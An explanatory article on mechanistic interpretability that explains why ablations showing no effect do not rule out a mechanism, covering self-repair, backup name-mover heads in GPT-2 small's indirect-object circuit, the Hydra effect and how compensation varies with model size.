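# Self-repair and backup circuits: why an ablation that changes nothing does not rule out a mechanism

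## What does an ablation experiment test?

Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of a trained neural network matter for what it does. A researcher disables one part of the network while it processes an input, then compares its output with that of the intact network. The method is common in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out in detail how neural networks compute their outputs.

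In a typical ablation experiment, a researcher suspects that a language model completes certain sentences by a particular mechanism, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The researcher disables the part that seems to do the copying, and the model still produces the right name. The researcher concludes that the model has no such mechanism.

An ablation that changes nothing often doesn't justify concluding that the ablated part of a language model is unimportant. When a part is removed, later parts change their outputs, and the change can restore some or all of what was lost. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes how ablation can therefore underestimate a part's importance and misattribute what it did.

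### How a transformer arrives at its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer computes, and later work on self-repair relies on this description. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every layer takes the current sum as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No layer overwrites the sum, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels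 it.

Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. Heads move information between positions. For example, if a short text says that John and Mary go to a shop and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", a head can carry the name Mary from near the start to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to what is in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to it in proportion to the neuron's activity.

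Here, "component" means any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, a neuron, an MLP layer or a whole attention layer. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour.

After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position is a plain sum of the token's starting vector *e* and the outputs of all the components:

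*z* = *e* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

The model then normalises this sum, which means dividing it by a number σ(*z*) that grows with the sum's overall size. Finally it compares the normalised sum with one stored vector *u* for each token *t* in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits:

logit(*t*) = *u*ₜ · *z* / σ(*z*)

A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

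Researchers often measure the difference between two logits. For the sentence about the milk, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This logit difference leaves out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name at that point. A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John". Because *z* is a sum, the logit difference is also a sum, with one term for each component, as long as σ(*z*) stays fixed.

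### Ablation as a test

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a forward pass with a value that lacks the information it normally carries. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different input. The choice of method can change the result. An ablation gives a null result when the measured output changes little or not at all.

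Ablation is valued partly because researchers were dissatisfied with earlier methods. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected that the field relied too heavily on persuasive pictures, such as heat maps over an image or the image that most excites a given neuron. They wanted hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They saw little value in predicting that a network will contain neurons selective for some feature, since such neurons might exist without affecting anything. They preferred the prediction that if this selectivity is necessary for accuracy, ablating the selective neurons will lower accuracy, because it specifies both a causal role and a result that would count against the hypothesis.

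An ablation that changes nothing is a null result, so the appeal of ablation as a falsifiable test depends on whether a null result rules out the proposed mechanism. Leavitt and Morcos recognized part of this problem. They noted that redundancy across neurons makes it hard to generalize from one neuron to the whole network, and that ablating single neurons cannot show whether a property is sufficient for good performance.

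Early research on attention heads similarly treated a map of where a head attends as an explanation of the model's decision, until later studies showed that very different maps could give identical predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this history in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They call head ablation the strongest available method for validating mechanistic explanations, but list compensation by other heads among its problems.

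### Direct and total effect

A component can raise the right answer's score directly, or it can supply something that later components need to raise it. The direct effect is what a component adds to the output score with all other components held at their normal values. The total effect is the change in the output when a researcher alters the component and lets everything downstream react. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Researchers can calculate the direct effect without an ablation as *u*ₜ · *c* / σ(*z*), where *c* is the component's output in the intact run.

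Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. A researcher ablates the head, and the logit falls by only 0.2. The head's own 0.5 is gone, so the rest of the network must be contributing 0.3 more than it did in the intact run. That 0.3 is the self-repair:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

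Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer on some input. If no later component depends on the head, ablating it lowers the logit by 0.5. If a later component depends on the head's output to add 0.3 of its own, the logit falls by 0.8. If the rest of the network makes up the whole 0.5, the logit doesn't change, and the experiment gives a null result even though the head adds 0.5 in the intact model.

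*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The paper also explains why the fall of 0.8 looked like the natural case before anyone had measured this carefully. Ablating a layer removes what it adds to the logits and may also break later components that relied on its output, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. This argument assumes that later components either carry on as before or do worse.

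Neither the direct effect nor the total effect is simply a measure of importance. A head that works at an early position in the sentence has no direct effect on the next token, because only another attention head can bring its output to the final position, but the model may fail without it. Comparing the two effects is informative mainly for components that write to the final position. For these, a large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that downstream components reacted to the ablation.

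### Repair within one forward pass

During self-repair, the weights stay fixed and each later component computes the same function of its input as it always does. Its output changes because the ablation has changed its input. The network does not have to detect damage and respond to it, as the word "repair" suggests. On the next forward pass without the ablation, the network behaves exactly as it did before.

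Relearning differs from self-repair, although the literature sometimes describes them in similar words. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to identify names of people, places and organisations in text. They then took the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names and permanently set their weights to zero. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then returned to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data.

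The damage in that experiment was visible, and the recovery came from new training that altered the weights. In self-repair, the researcher never sees the output fail and then recover, because the first measurement already includes the compensation. Khemais (2026) makes this point in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, noting that an ablation-based importance score describes a network that has already partly repaired the damage. Some researchers delete a component by editing the weights instead of intervening on a single pass, but this does not avoid the problem. Unless someone retrains the network, the later layers are unchanged and can react in the same way on every pass.

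### What a null result might support

Someone who ablates a component and sees no change could have any of these claims in mind:

- This component is not needed. The model can produce the same output on these inputs without the component's normal contribution.
- This component is not used. In the undisturbed model, it contributes nothing to the output.
- The model has no such mechanism. No set of components, here or elsewhere in the network, carries out the suspected computation.

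An ablation most directly tests whether the model needs a component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines single-head ablations in a model with 144 heads and concludes that neither a positive nor a null result is "self-certifying". A researcher has to verify that the intervention removed what it was meant to remove, that the measure was not already at its ceiling or floor, and that the effect differs from that of ablating comparable heads, on data not used to choose the head. If these checks pass, the researcher can reasonably conclude from a null result that the model did not need the component for these inputs, by this measure and with this replacement value.

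A model may still use a component whose ablation changes nothing. For example, the intact model uses the head with a direct effect of 0.5 on that input, but it can also do without the head because compensation is full. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, which is on if at least one of its inputs is on, so switching off one input changes nothing while the other is on.

Self-repair is not the only way to get this pattern, either. Khemais shows that it can arise in a purely additive model, where no component reacts to any other. Suppose that two components each add 3 to a logit difference that would be −1 without them. The intact model has a logit difference of 5. Without either one of the components it has 2, and the right answer still wins. Without both it has −1, and the wrong answer wins. A researcher who checks only which answer comes out on top gets a null result for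 each component separately, though both are at work in every run and there has been no repair at all. (Someone watching the logit difference itself would have seen it drop from 5 to 2. With full self-repair even that would not move.)

The claim that the model has no such mechanism is the strongest, because it covers the whole network and the experiment ablated only one component. To infer it from the null result, a researcher has to assume that the mechanism could only be in that component and that no other component would compensate for the ablation. Backup heads violate the second assumption, because they contribute more to a task when the heads that normally do it are ablated.

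*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ablating every component in turn can fail to reveal a mechanism. The paper constructs a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component look identical in the intact model: they have the same activity, the same influence on the output as measured by derivatives, and no effect when ablated alone. They differ only after the primary components are removed. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the primary component alone changes nothing because the backup takes over, and ablating the backup alone changes nothing because it was dormant. Testing components one at a time therefore misses both copies of the mechanism.

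A network could also use a variable through a route that none of the usual tests would detect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) grants this possibility in passing, though it is about the evidence for claims about how models explain their own decisions and focuses mostly on positive results that people over-interpret.

Current research does sometimes treat a weak effect as evidence that a mechanism is absent, in some cases while stating the caveat. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether a model that has just read the first sentence of a story has already planned which animal the next sentence will mention. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the animal from the model's internal activity, and then intervened on the features the probes found. They swapped activations rather than ablating them, but the inference has the same form. The intervention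 did not produce the causal impact that their definition of planning requires. They noted that if several features carried the plan, a strong effect would require finding and changing all of them, but they still judged it unlikely that the model was planning.

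## What happened when GPT-2's name-copying heads were removed?

Researchers first came across self-repair in 2022, while checking their explanation of how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to identify the individual heads that produce this behaviour. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the resulting circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and researchers still use it to test new methods for finding important components.

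### The Mary and John task

The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, or the person who receives something. John is the subject and appears twice. A simple rule solves every sentence of this kind: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

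Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from short lists of common words. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit that was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

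### The circuit

Working backwards from the output, the researchers used path patching to measure each attention head's direct effect on the logits. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it would have made on a sentence containing three unrelated names, where no name is the right answer, and held all the other heads at their normal outputs.

Replacing the direct contribution of three heads, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, caused a large drop in the logit difference. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. At the last position in the sentence, the three heads attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average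 head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, reducing its loss when its guess is wrong.

The name movers can only copy the right name if something directs their attention to it. Three groups of heads do most of this work:

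- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- **Induction heads** usually continue repeated sequences: if B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A comes up again. In this task they supply a second signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred. They rely on previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came just before.
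- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the last position. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from both occurrences of that name.

An experiment on the S-inhibition heads supports this account. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the signals about which name was repeated, and where, were reversed. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers now copied "John". In a recent replication, *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) found the same three name movers and two negative name movers, but the S-inhibition heads had the expected influence on only two of the three name movers.

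### Removing the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues wanted to be sure that they had not missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found at the same time, replacing each head's output with its average output on sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to output, but keeps whatever is constant across such sentences, such as the fact that the head outputs some name.

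The researchers removed the three name-copying heads that did the most to promote the right answer. "To our surprise, the circuit still worked," they wrote. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

The researchers then repeated the path patching on the ablated model. Heads that had made small positive contributions before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, L10H7, now increased it. The researchers excluded heads that already belonged to another group in the circuit and kept those whose direct effect on the logit difference was above 2%. They named the remaining eight heads backup name movers. They described this choice as arbitrary and said that the exact selection made little difference to how the circuit behaved. The circuit has 26 heads, including these eight.

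Four of the eight backup heads (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) resembled name movers, attending to "Mary" and copying it. L10H2 and L11H9 attended equally to both names and copied both. L11H2 attended more to "John" and mainly promoted "John". L9H7 attended to the second "John" and suppressed that name.

Rushing and Nanda credit this experiment with the first discovery of self-repair, and later work has reproduced the effect. When Makou and colleagues ablated the three name movers, again by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. They noted that their result does not show these heads to be necessary for the answer. The experiments in *ObserverBench* (2026) also reproduce the backup behaviour when whole groups of heads are ablated at a time.

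### Where the replacement came from

Gong and colleagues measured in more detail how backup heads take over from name movers. They calculated how much each head added directly to the logit difference, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers ablated.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
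| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The first three rows do not add up exactly to the last, because the MLP layers and the token's starting vector also contribute.)

Gong and colleagues found a loss of 11%, while Wang and colleagues reported 5%. Both studied the same model, but its intact score was 2.57 for Gong and colleagues and 3.56 for Wang and colleagues because they tested it on different sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, while Gong and colleagues used a single template, with 96 prompts in each of four random samples. The ablations also differed, because Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, which removes the constant part that an average output keeps. The two percentages therefore measure slightly different things, and neither corrects the other. Both losses are small beside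 the 2.52 that the name movers add directly.

The table shows that the eight backup heads already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. Wang and colleagues wrote that these heads copy names to the output only when the regular name movers are ablated, but they are better described as weak contributors that become stronger.

The backups also do only about half of the repair. Together, the other 133 heads recover slightly more, going from opposing the right answer to supporting it. At least part of this recovery must come from the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating L10H7 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, because the head suppresses the right name. Once the name movers are ablated, removing L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 0.27. None of the eight backups shows as large a change in its effect. The likely reason is copy suppression, in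 which a head pushes down a name that earlier heads have already promoted. With the name movers gone, there is less to push down.

The change is also gradual. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output to zero in steps of a quarter. The backups' outputs grew at each step and ended 4%, 8%, 11% and 15% larger than in the intact model. These figures show no sign of a damage threshold at which the backups switch on.

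Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that the ablation does not recruit anything. Of the ten heads in this circuit that their intervention could reach, seven changed their contribution in proportion to how much of the original signal was left. All seven already opposed that signal in the intact model, so removing the signal lifts that opposition. A head can contain such an opposing part and still help with the task on balance, so their account is compatible with backup heads that contribute a little in the intact model.

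Finally, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and the backups together. When they ablated each of the eleven heads alone, the drops in logit difference added up to 0.67. Ablating all eleven at once lowered the logit difference by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. For the three name movers, the joint drop of 0.28 was close to the sum of the single drops, 0.30. The extra damage appeared only when both groups were ablated. With all eleven heads ablated, the logit difference was still about 1.27 and the model preferred the right name on 71% of the prompts, so these heads are not the only way GPT-2 small can do this task.

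### Two kinds of backup

If a head takes over from the name movers, ablating it should do more damage once the name movers are ablated too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for each of the eight backup heads on 1,000 sentences. They replaced a head's output with its output on a matching sentence with unrelated names, first in the intact model and then with all three name movers ablated in the same way. In the table below, a positive number means ablating the head lowers the logit difference, so the head was helping.

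| Head | Behaviour described by Wang and colleagues | Loss with name movers intact | Loss with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| L10H1 | like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| L9H0 | like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| L10H2 | copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H9 | copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
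| L11H2 | mainly promotes the repeated name | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L9H7 | writes against the repeated name | +0.34 | +0.36 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so by this measure they don't compensate for their removal. The fourth, L10H6, has a moderately larger effect when the name movers are removed.

The largest increases come from heads that seemed less suited to serve as backups. L10H2 copies both names and hardly matters in the intact model, but its effect grows about sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.31, when the name movers are ablated. L11H2 promotes the wrong name and harms performance in the intact model, but helps after the ablation. It accounts for more than half of the total increase across the eight heads. L9H7 hardly acts as a backup, since ablating it already does more damage in the intact model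 than ablating any of the other seven, and that damage barely changes when the name movers are ablated.

So the label "backup name mover" covers both heads that always do the same job in parallel and heads whose role changes when the name movers are removed. A researcher who searched for backups among heads that behave like name movers would find mostly the parallel ones.

### Why the two measures pick out different heads

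Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct contribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from ablating them. The two measures can disagree for at least two reasons.

The selection rule applied a 2% threshold to each head's direct effect after the name movers were removed. It did not require that effect to have grown, so a head that contributed the same amount before and after could pass.

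The other is that backups can themselves be subject to self-repair. Suppose that a head in layer 10 adds more to the right answer once the name movers are missing. If a researcher then ablates this head too, heads in layer 11 may compensate, and the output may change no more than if the head had been ablated in the intact model, even though its direct contribution has grown. This could explain the results for L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which all have at least one attention layer after them, but the published figures don't settle whether it does. L11H2 is in the last layer, so no later attention head can compensate for its loss.

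L9H6, a name mover, has one of the three largest direct effects in the model, both in the original study and in the replication by Makou and colleagues. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated it alone, the logit difference rose by 0.47. L9H6 ranked 142nd out of 144 heads by the damage its ablation causes, with only the two negative name movers below it. A researcher relying on single-head ablations would have concluded that L9H6 works against the task, when it is one of the main heads that copy the right name.

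The original paper's appendix contains a hint of this. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, with all other heads ablated. After they had removed L9H9 and L10H0, removing L9H6 as well raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Direct contributions can mislead too. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their direct contribution rose when the name movers were ablated. A head on the original list of backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head 97% of the time, partly because Wang and colleagues had drawn up that list from direct effects. But the top eight repeatedly included L10H7, the negative name mover. Its contribution rises sharply because it stops suppressing the right name, and a ranking by increases alone cannot distinguish this from a head taking over the copying.

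Gong and colleagues also ranked the heads by how much more damage ablating each one did once the name movers were gone, a method they call conditional co-ablation. This ranking matched the original list slightly less well, at 94%. They then removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking in turn, and compared the results with removing the name movers and the eight listed backups. Neither set matched that result closely, but the top eight by conditional co-ablation came closer, with an average gap in logit difference of 0.99, against 1.33 for the top eight by direct contribution.

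The original list of backups is probably incomplete as well. Gong and colleagues also searched the intact model for backups, looking for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little. They found five, two of which (L11H1 and L11H6) were not on the original list. When the name movers were removed, the five as a group responded more strongly than comparable heads from the same layers.

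## How much of the damage do language models make up for?

The name-copying experiments covered one small model and one kind of sentence. Two later studies measured compensation more widely. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model during factual recall. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. Both studies found that compensation is common and usually incomplete, but their results differ on how regular it is.

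### Whole layers during factual recall

McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They applied resample ablation to one layer at a time, at the last position, and averaged over 15 replacements because a single one gave erratic results. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

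In their examples, ablating one attention layer, such as layer 18, made attention layer 20 contribute more to that token than it did in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They admit that the comparison is loose, since the Hydra came out stronger and the network doesn't. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers, which lowered the token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

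To put a number on all this, the researchers defined the compensatory effect of an ablation. It adds up the changes in direct effect over every attention and MLP layer downstream of the ablated one:

compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect in the intact model)

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit, and ablating it raises a later attention layer's contribution from 0.3 to 1.1 and a later MLP layer's from −0.9 to −0.3. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is 70% of the loss, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

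For each layer, McGrath and colleagues compared the compensatory effect with the layer's direct effect across all the prompts and fitted a line. The slope is the share of the lost contribution that later layers make up. For attention layers past layer 13, the slope was always below one, so compensation was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored roughly 70% of the lost logit.

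The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This means that layer 23's contribution on a given prompt closely predicted the compensation, not that later layers restored 92% of the loss.

How much compensation can be measured, and where it comes from, depends on which layer is ablated. Ablating an early layer changed the output greatly, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so this measure had little to compare. The last layers have a direct effect, but few layers follow them that could compensate. When earlier layers were ablated, changes in attention layers contributed considerably more to the compensation. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers. The tightest fit in the study therefore mostly reflects MLP layers that stop suppressing a token, rather than an attention layer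 taking over the ablated layer's role.

### Do important components withstand ablation better?

McGrath and colleagues warned, based on these results, that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its loss. If so, researchers who rank components by the damage their ablation does would most often misjudge the most important ones.

The regression alone doesn't establish this. If later layers always restored 70% of the loss, ablating a component that adds 2.0 to the logit would lower the logit by 0.6, and ablating one that adds 0.5 would lower it by 0.15. Both components would look less important than they are, but they would keep their order. The order changes only when the restored share differs between components, and that share does vary with depth. The change can be large: the name mover L9H6 has a large direct effect but ranks very low by ablation.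 So the remark describes a real danger, but it doesn't hold for every component.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried. They argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even underestimating a component's importance by a large proportion will seldom change whether a researcher counts it as part of a circuit. They expect errors mainly for borderline components and when the compensation is complete or more than complete.

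### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a single head is less drastic than ablating a whole layer, and might give cleaner results. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head, one at a time, on a million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training set. They too used resample ablation, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the token that actually came next.

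Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair, the change in that logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, can also be negative. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowered the logit by 0.8, the self-repair would be −0.3. They call this downstream breakage rather than repair, because later components have done worse without the head.

A head contributes substantially to the right token only on a small fraction of text, so an average over all text would mostly measure self-repair on tokens where removing the head does little direct damage. Rushing and Nanda therefore compared models using only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family they tested. These figures are not averages over all text.

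Rushing and Nanda call self-repair "imperfect" because, on average, ablating one of these heads still causes a small but noticeable drop in the logit. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B have no attention or MLP layer after them, but the final normalisation still partly compensates for their ablation.

They also call it "noisy", because the amount varies widely from head to head and, for one head, from token to token. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads, L22H11 and L20H6, showed self-repair on average, but with very wide scatter. For L20H14, there was no clear relation between how much the head contributed and how much the logit changed without it, even though its contributions were sizeable. This may mean that the network makes up for this head almost completely.

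On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the loss, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and the logit rises by 0.1 when a researcher ablates the head. Self-repair is then 0.6, or 120% of the head's contribution. The head would appear harmful to a researcher who looked only at that token.

This variation makes percentages unreliable. If a head adds only 0.01 to a logit and the rest of the network shifts by 0.2, the self-repair is 2,000% of the direct effect, and a few such tokens can distort an average. Capping each token's percentage between 0% and 100% limits these extremes, but it hides both overcorrection and breakage. Rushing and Nanda gave no single figure for how much of a head's contribution models restore, and they rejected any simple rule such as "70% for all late heads".

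### Is the noise partly in the method?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation follows a simpler rule than this scatter suggests. They had four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

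The researchers then shifted the activity of these neurons in steps from its normal level towards its level on the partner statement. At each step they measured the contribution of 81 later units, mostly individual neurons and similar small parts. As the signal weakened, the contribution of 68 units changed reliably and roughly linearly, with 52 shifting towards the right verdict and 16 away from it. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two further steps with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range.

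On this account, an ordinary ablation removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, and sometimes reverses the signal. Replacing a head's output with one taken from random text might cancel half of the head's signal on one prompt and reverse it on the next. Some of the noise in earlier studies would then come from the ablation itself.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the noise it accounts for. The experiment used a single task, matched pairs of statements, averages over several hundred pairs, and units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Nobody has yet shown that the scatter Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text disappears when the size of the intervention is controlled.

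### Heads that seemed to have no backup

Rushing and Nanda note anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to benefit from self-repair. They suggest that models may rely on dedicated heads for such basic operations. For previous-token heads, there is also the simpler explanation that they mainly supply information to later heads and have little direct effect, so a measure based on direct effects would have little to detect.

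Figures from Gong and colleagues partly fit the observation. In GPT-2 small, ablating the induction heads of the name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.34, and ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31, while ablating the name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Even after any compensation, ablating either group of earlier heads removed about half of the model's preference for the right name.

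Tests on repeated text point the other way. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), models read a block of random tokens twice and predict the second copy better than the first. Ablating each model's five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this improvement. Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing each model's four strongest induction heads and ten heads that their method had picked as likely backups did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

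Behavioural tests give mixed results. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), models tolerated the loss of some induction heads on tasks where the repeated pattern was in the meaning. On tasks with a surface pattern, removing three induction heads even improved performance. But the same kind of ablation easily made Llama 3.1 8B fail.

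The later results show that models have induction heads beyond the few strongest. They don't necessarily show self-repair, since the remaining heads may have been doing the same work all along. In three of the eight models that Gong and colleagues tested, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the suspected backups. To show repair, a study has to establish that the remaining heads contribute more after the ablation than before. Gong and colleagues looked for such a response to the loss of induction heads and found that the heads whose importance grew most tended to be the ones whose response helped most, but the correlation was weak, at 0.19. The original anecdote is probably too strong as a general claim, but how much models repair the loss of induction heads remains unclear.

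### Does repair shrink as models grow?

Few measurements exist for newer and larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison across sizes, testing six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same text in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the researchers ablated the heads that retrieve the right name.

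The researchers first removed ten heads from each model. The 410-million-parameter model made up for about 80% of the lost contribution, and the 12-billion-parameter model made up for about 29%. But the contribution removed varied between models, from about 1.3 to 3.7 logits. The researchers therefore adjusted the ablations to remove about 0.8 logits from each model and tested them on 2,000 new prompts.

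| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means that the logit difference rose. In the three smallest models, the network slightly more than made up for the loss, so a researcher looking only at the output would have seen no damage, or even a small improvement. In the two largest, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output. Most of the difference between the smaller and larger models appears between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

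Larger models make up for a smaller share of the damage, even though more heads contribute. At 1 billion parameters, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful changes among the remaining heads, while at 12 billion it took 34 heads to reach 90%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may cancel some of the help when it comes from many heads, but they haven't tested this.

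They found a similar trend when they instead damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, as engineers do so that models need less memory. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, a model family from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

The study covers one task and one trained model of each size, so the differences could partly reflect how individual training runs turned out. That is too little evidence to conclude that self-repair is a problem only in small models. The 7-billion-parameter model of McGrath and colleagues made up for about 70% of the damage in its middle layers, against 32% for the Pythia model of nearly the same size. But the two studies ablated different things (whole layers and selected heads) on different tasks and used different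 scores, so we can learn little about either model from the gap. Even when a model makes up for only a third of the damage, the loss of a weak component can go unnoticed.

None of these studies measured repair in a model with more than 12 billion parameters. No comparable measurement appears to exist for the much larger models in commercial use.

### Repair that these measures miss

Nearly all of these figures are for direct effects on the next token, but much of what a network computes has no such effect. In the name task, for example, the duplicate-token heads act several words before the model has to answer. If a researcher ablates one of them and another head supplies the same signal, the final logit doesn't change, and neither does the ablated head's direct effect, which was zero to begin with. Rushing and Nanda's formula then gives a self-repair of 0 − 0 = 0, even though the other head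 compensated completely. They call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

McGrath and colleagues faced the same limit. When attention layer 20 contributed more after an ablation, it might have restored only the score of the expected token, or it might also have replaced information that the ablated layer would have passed on to later layers. The researchers couldn't distinguish these possibilities with their measurements, and they left open whether there is a Hydra effect for such internal information.

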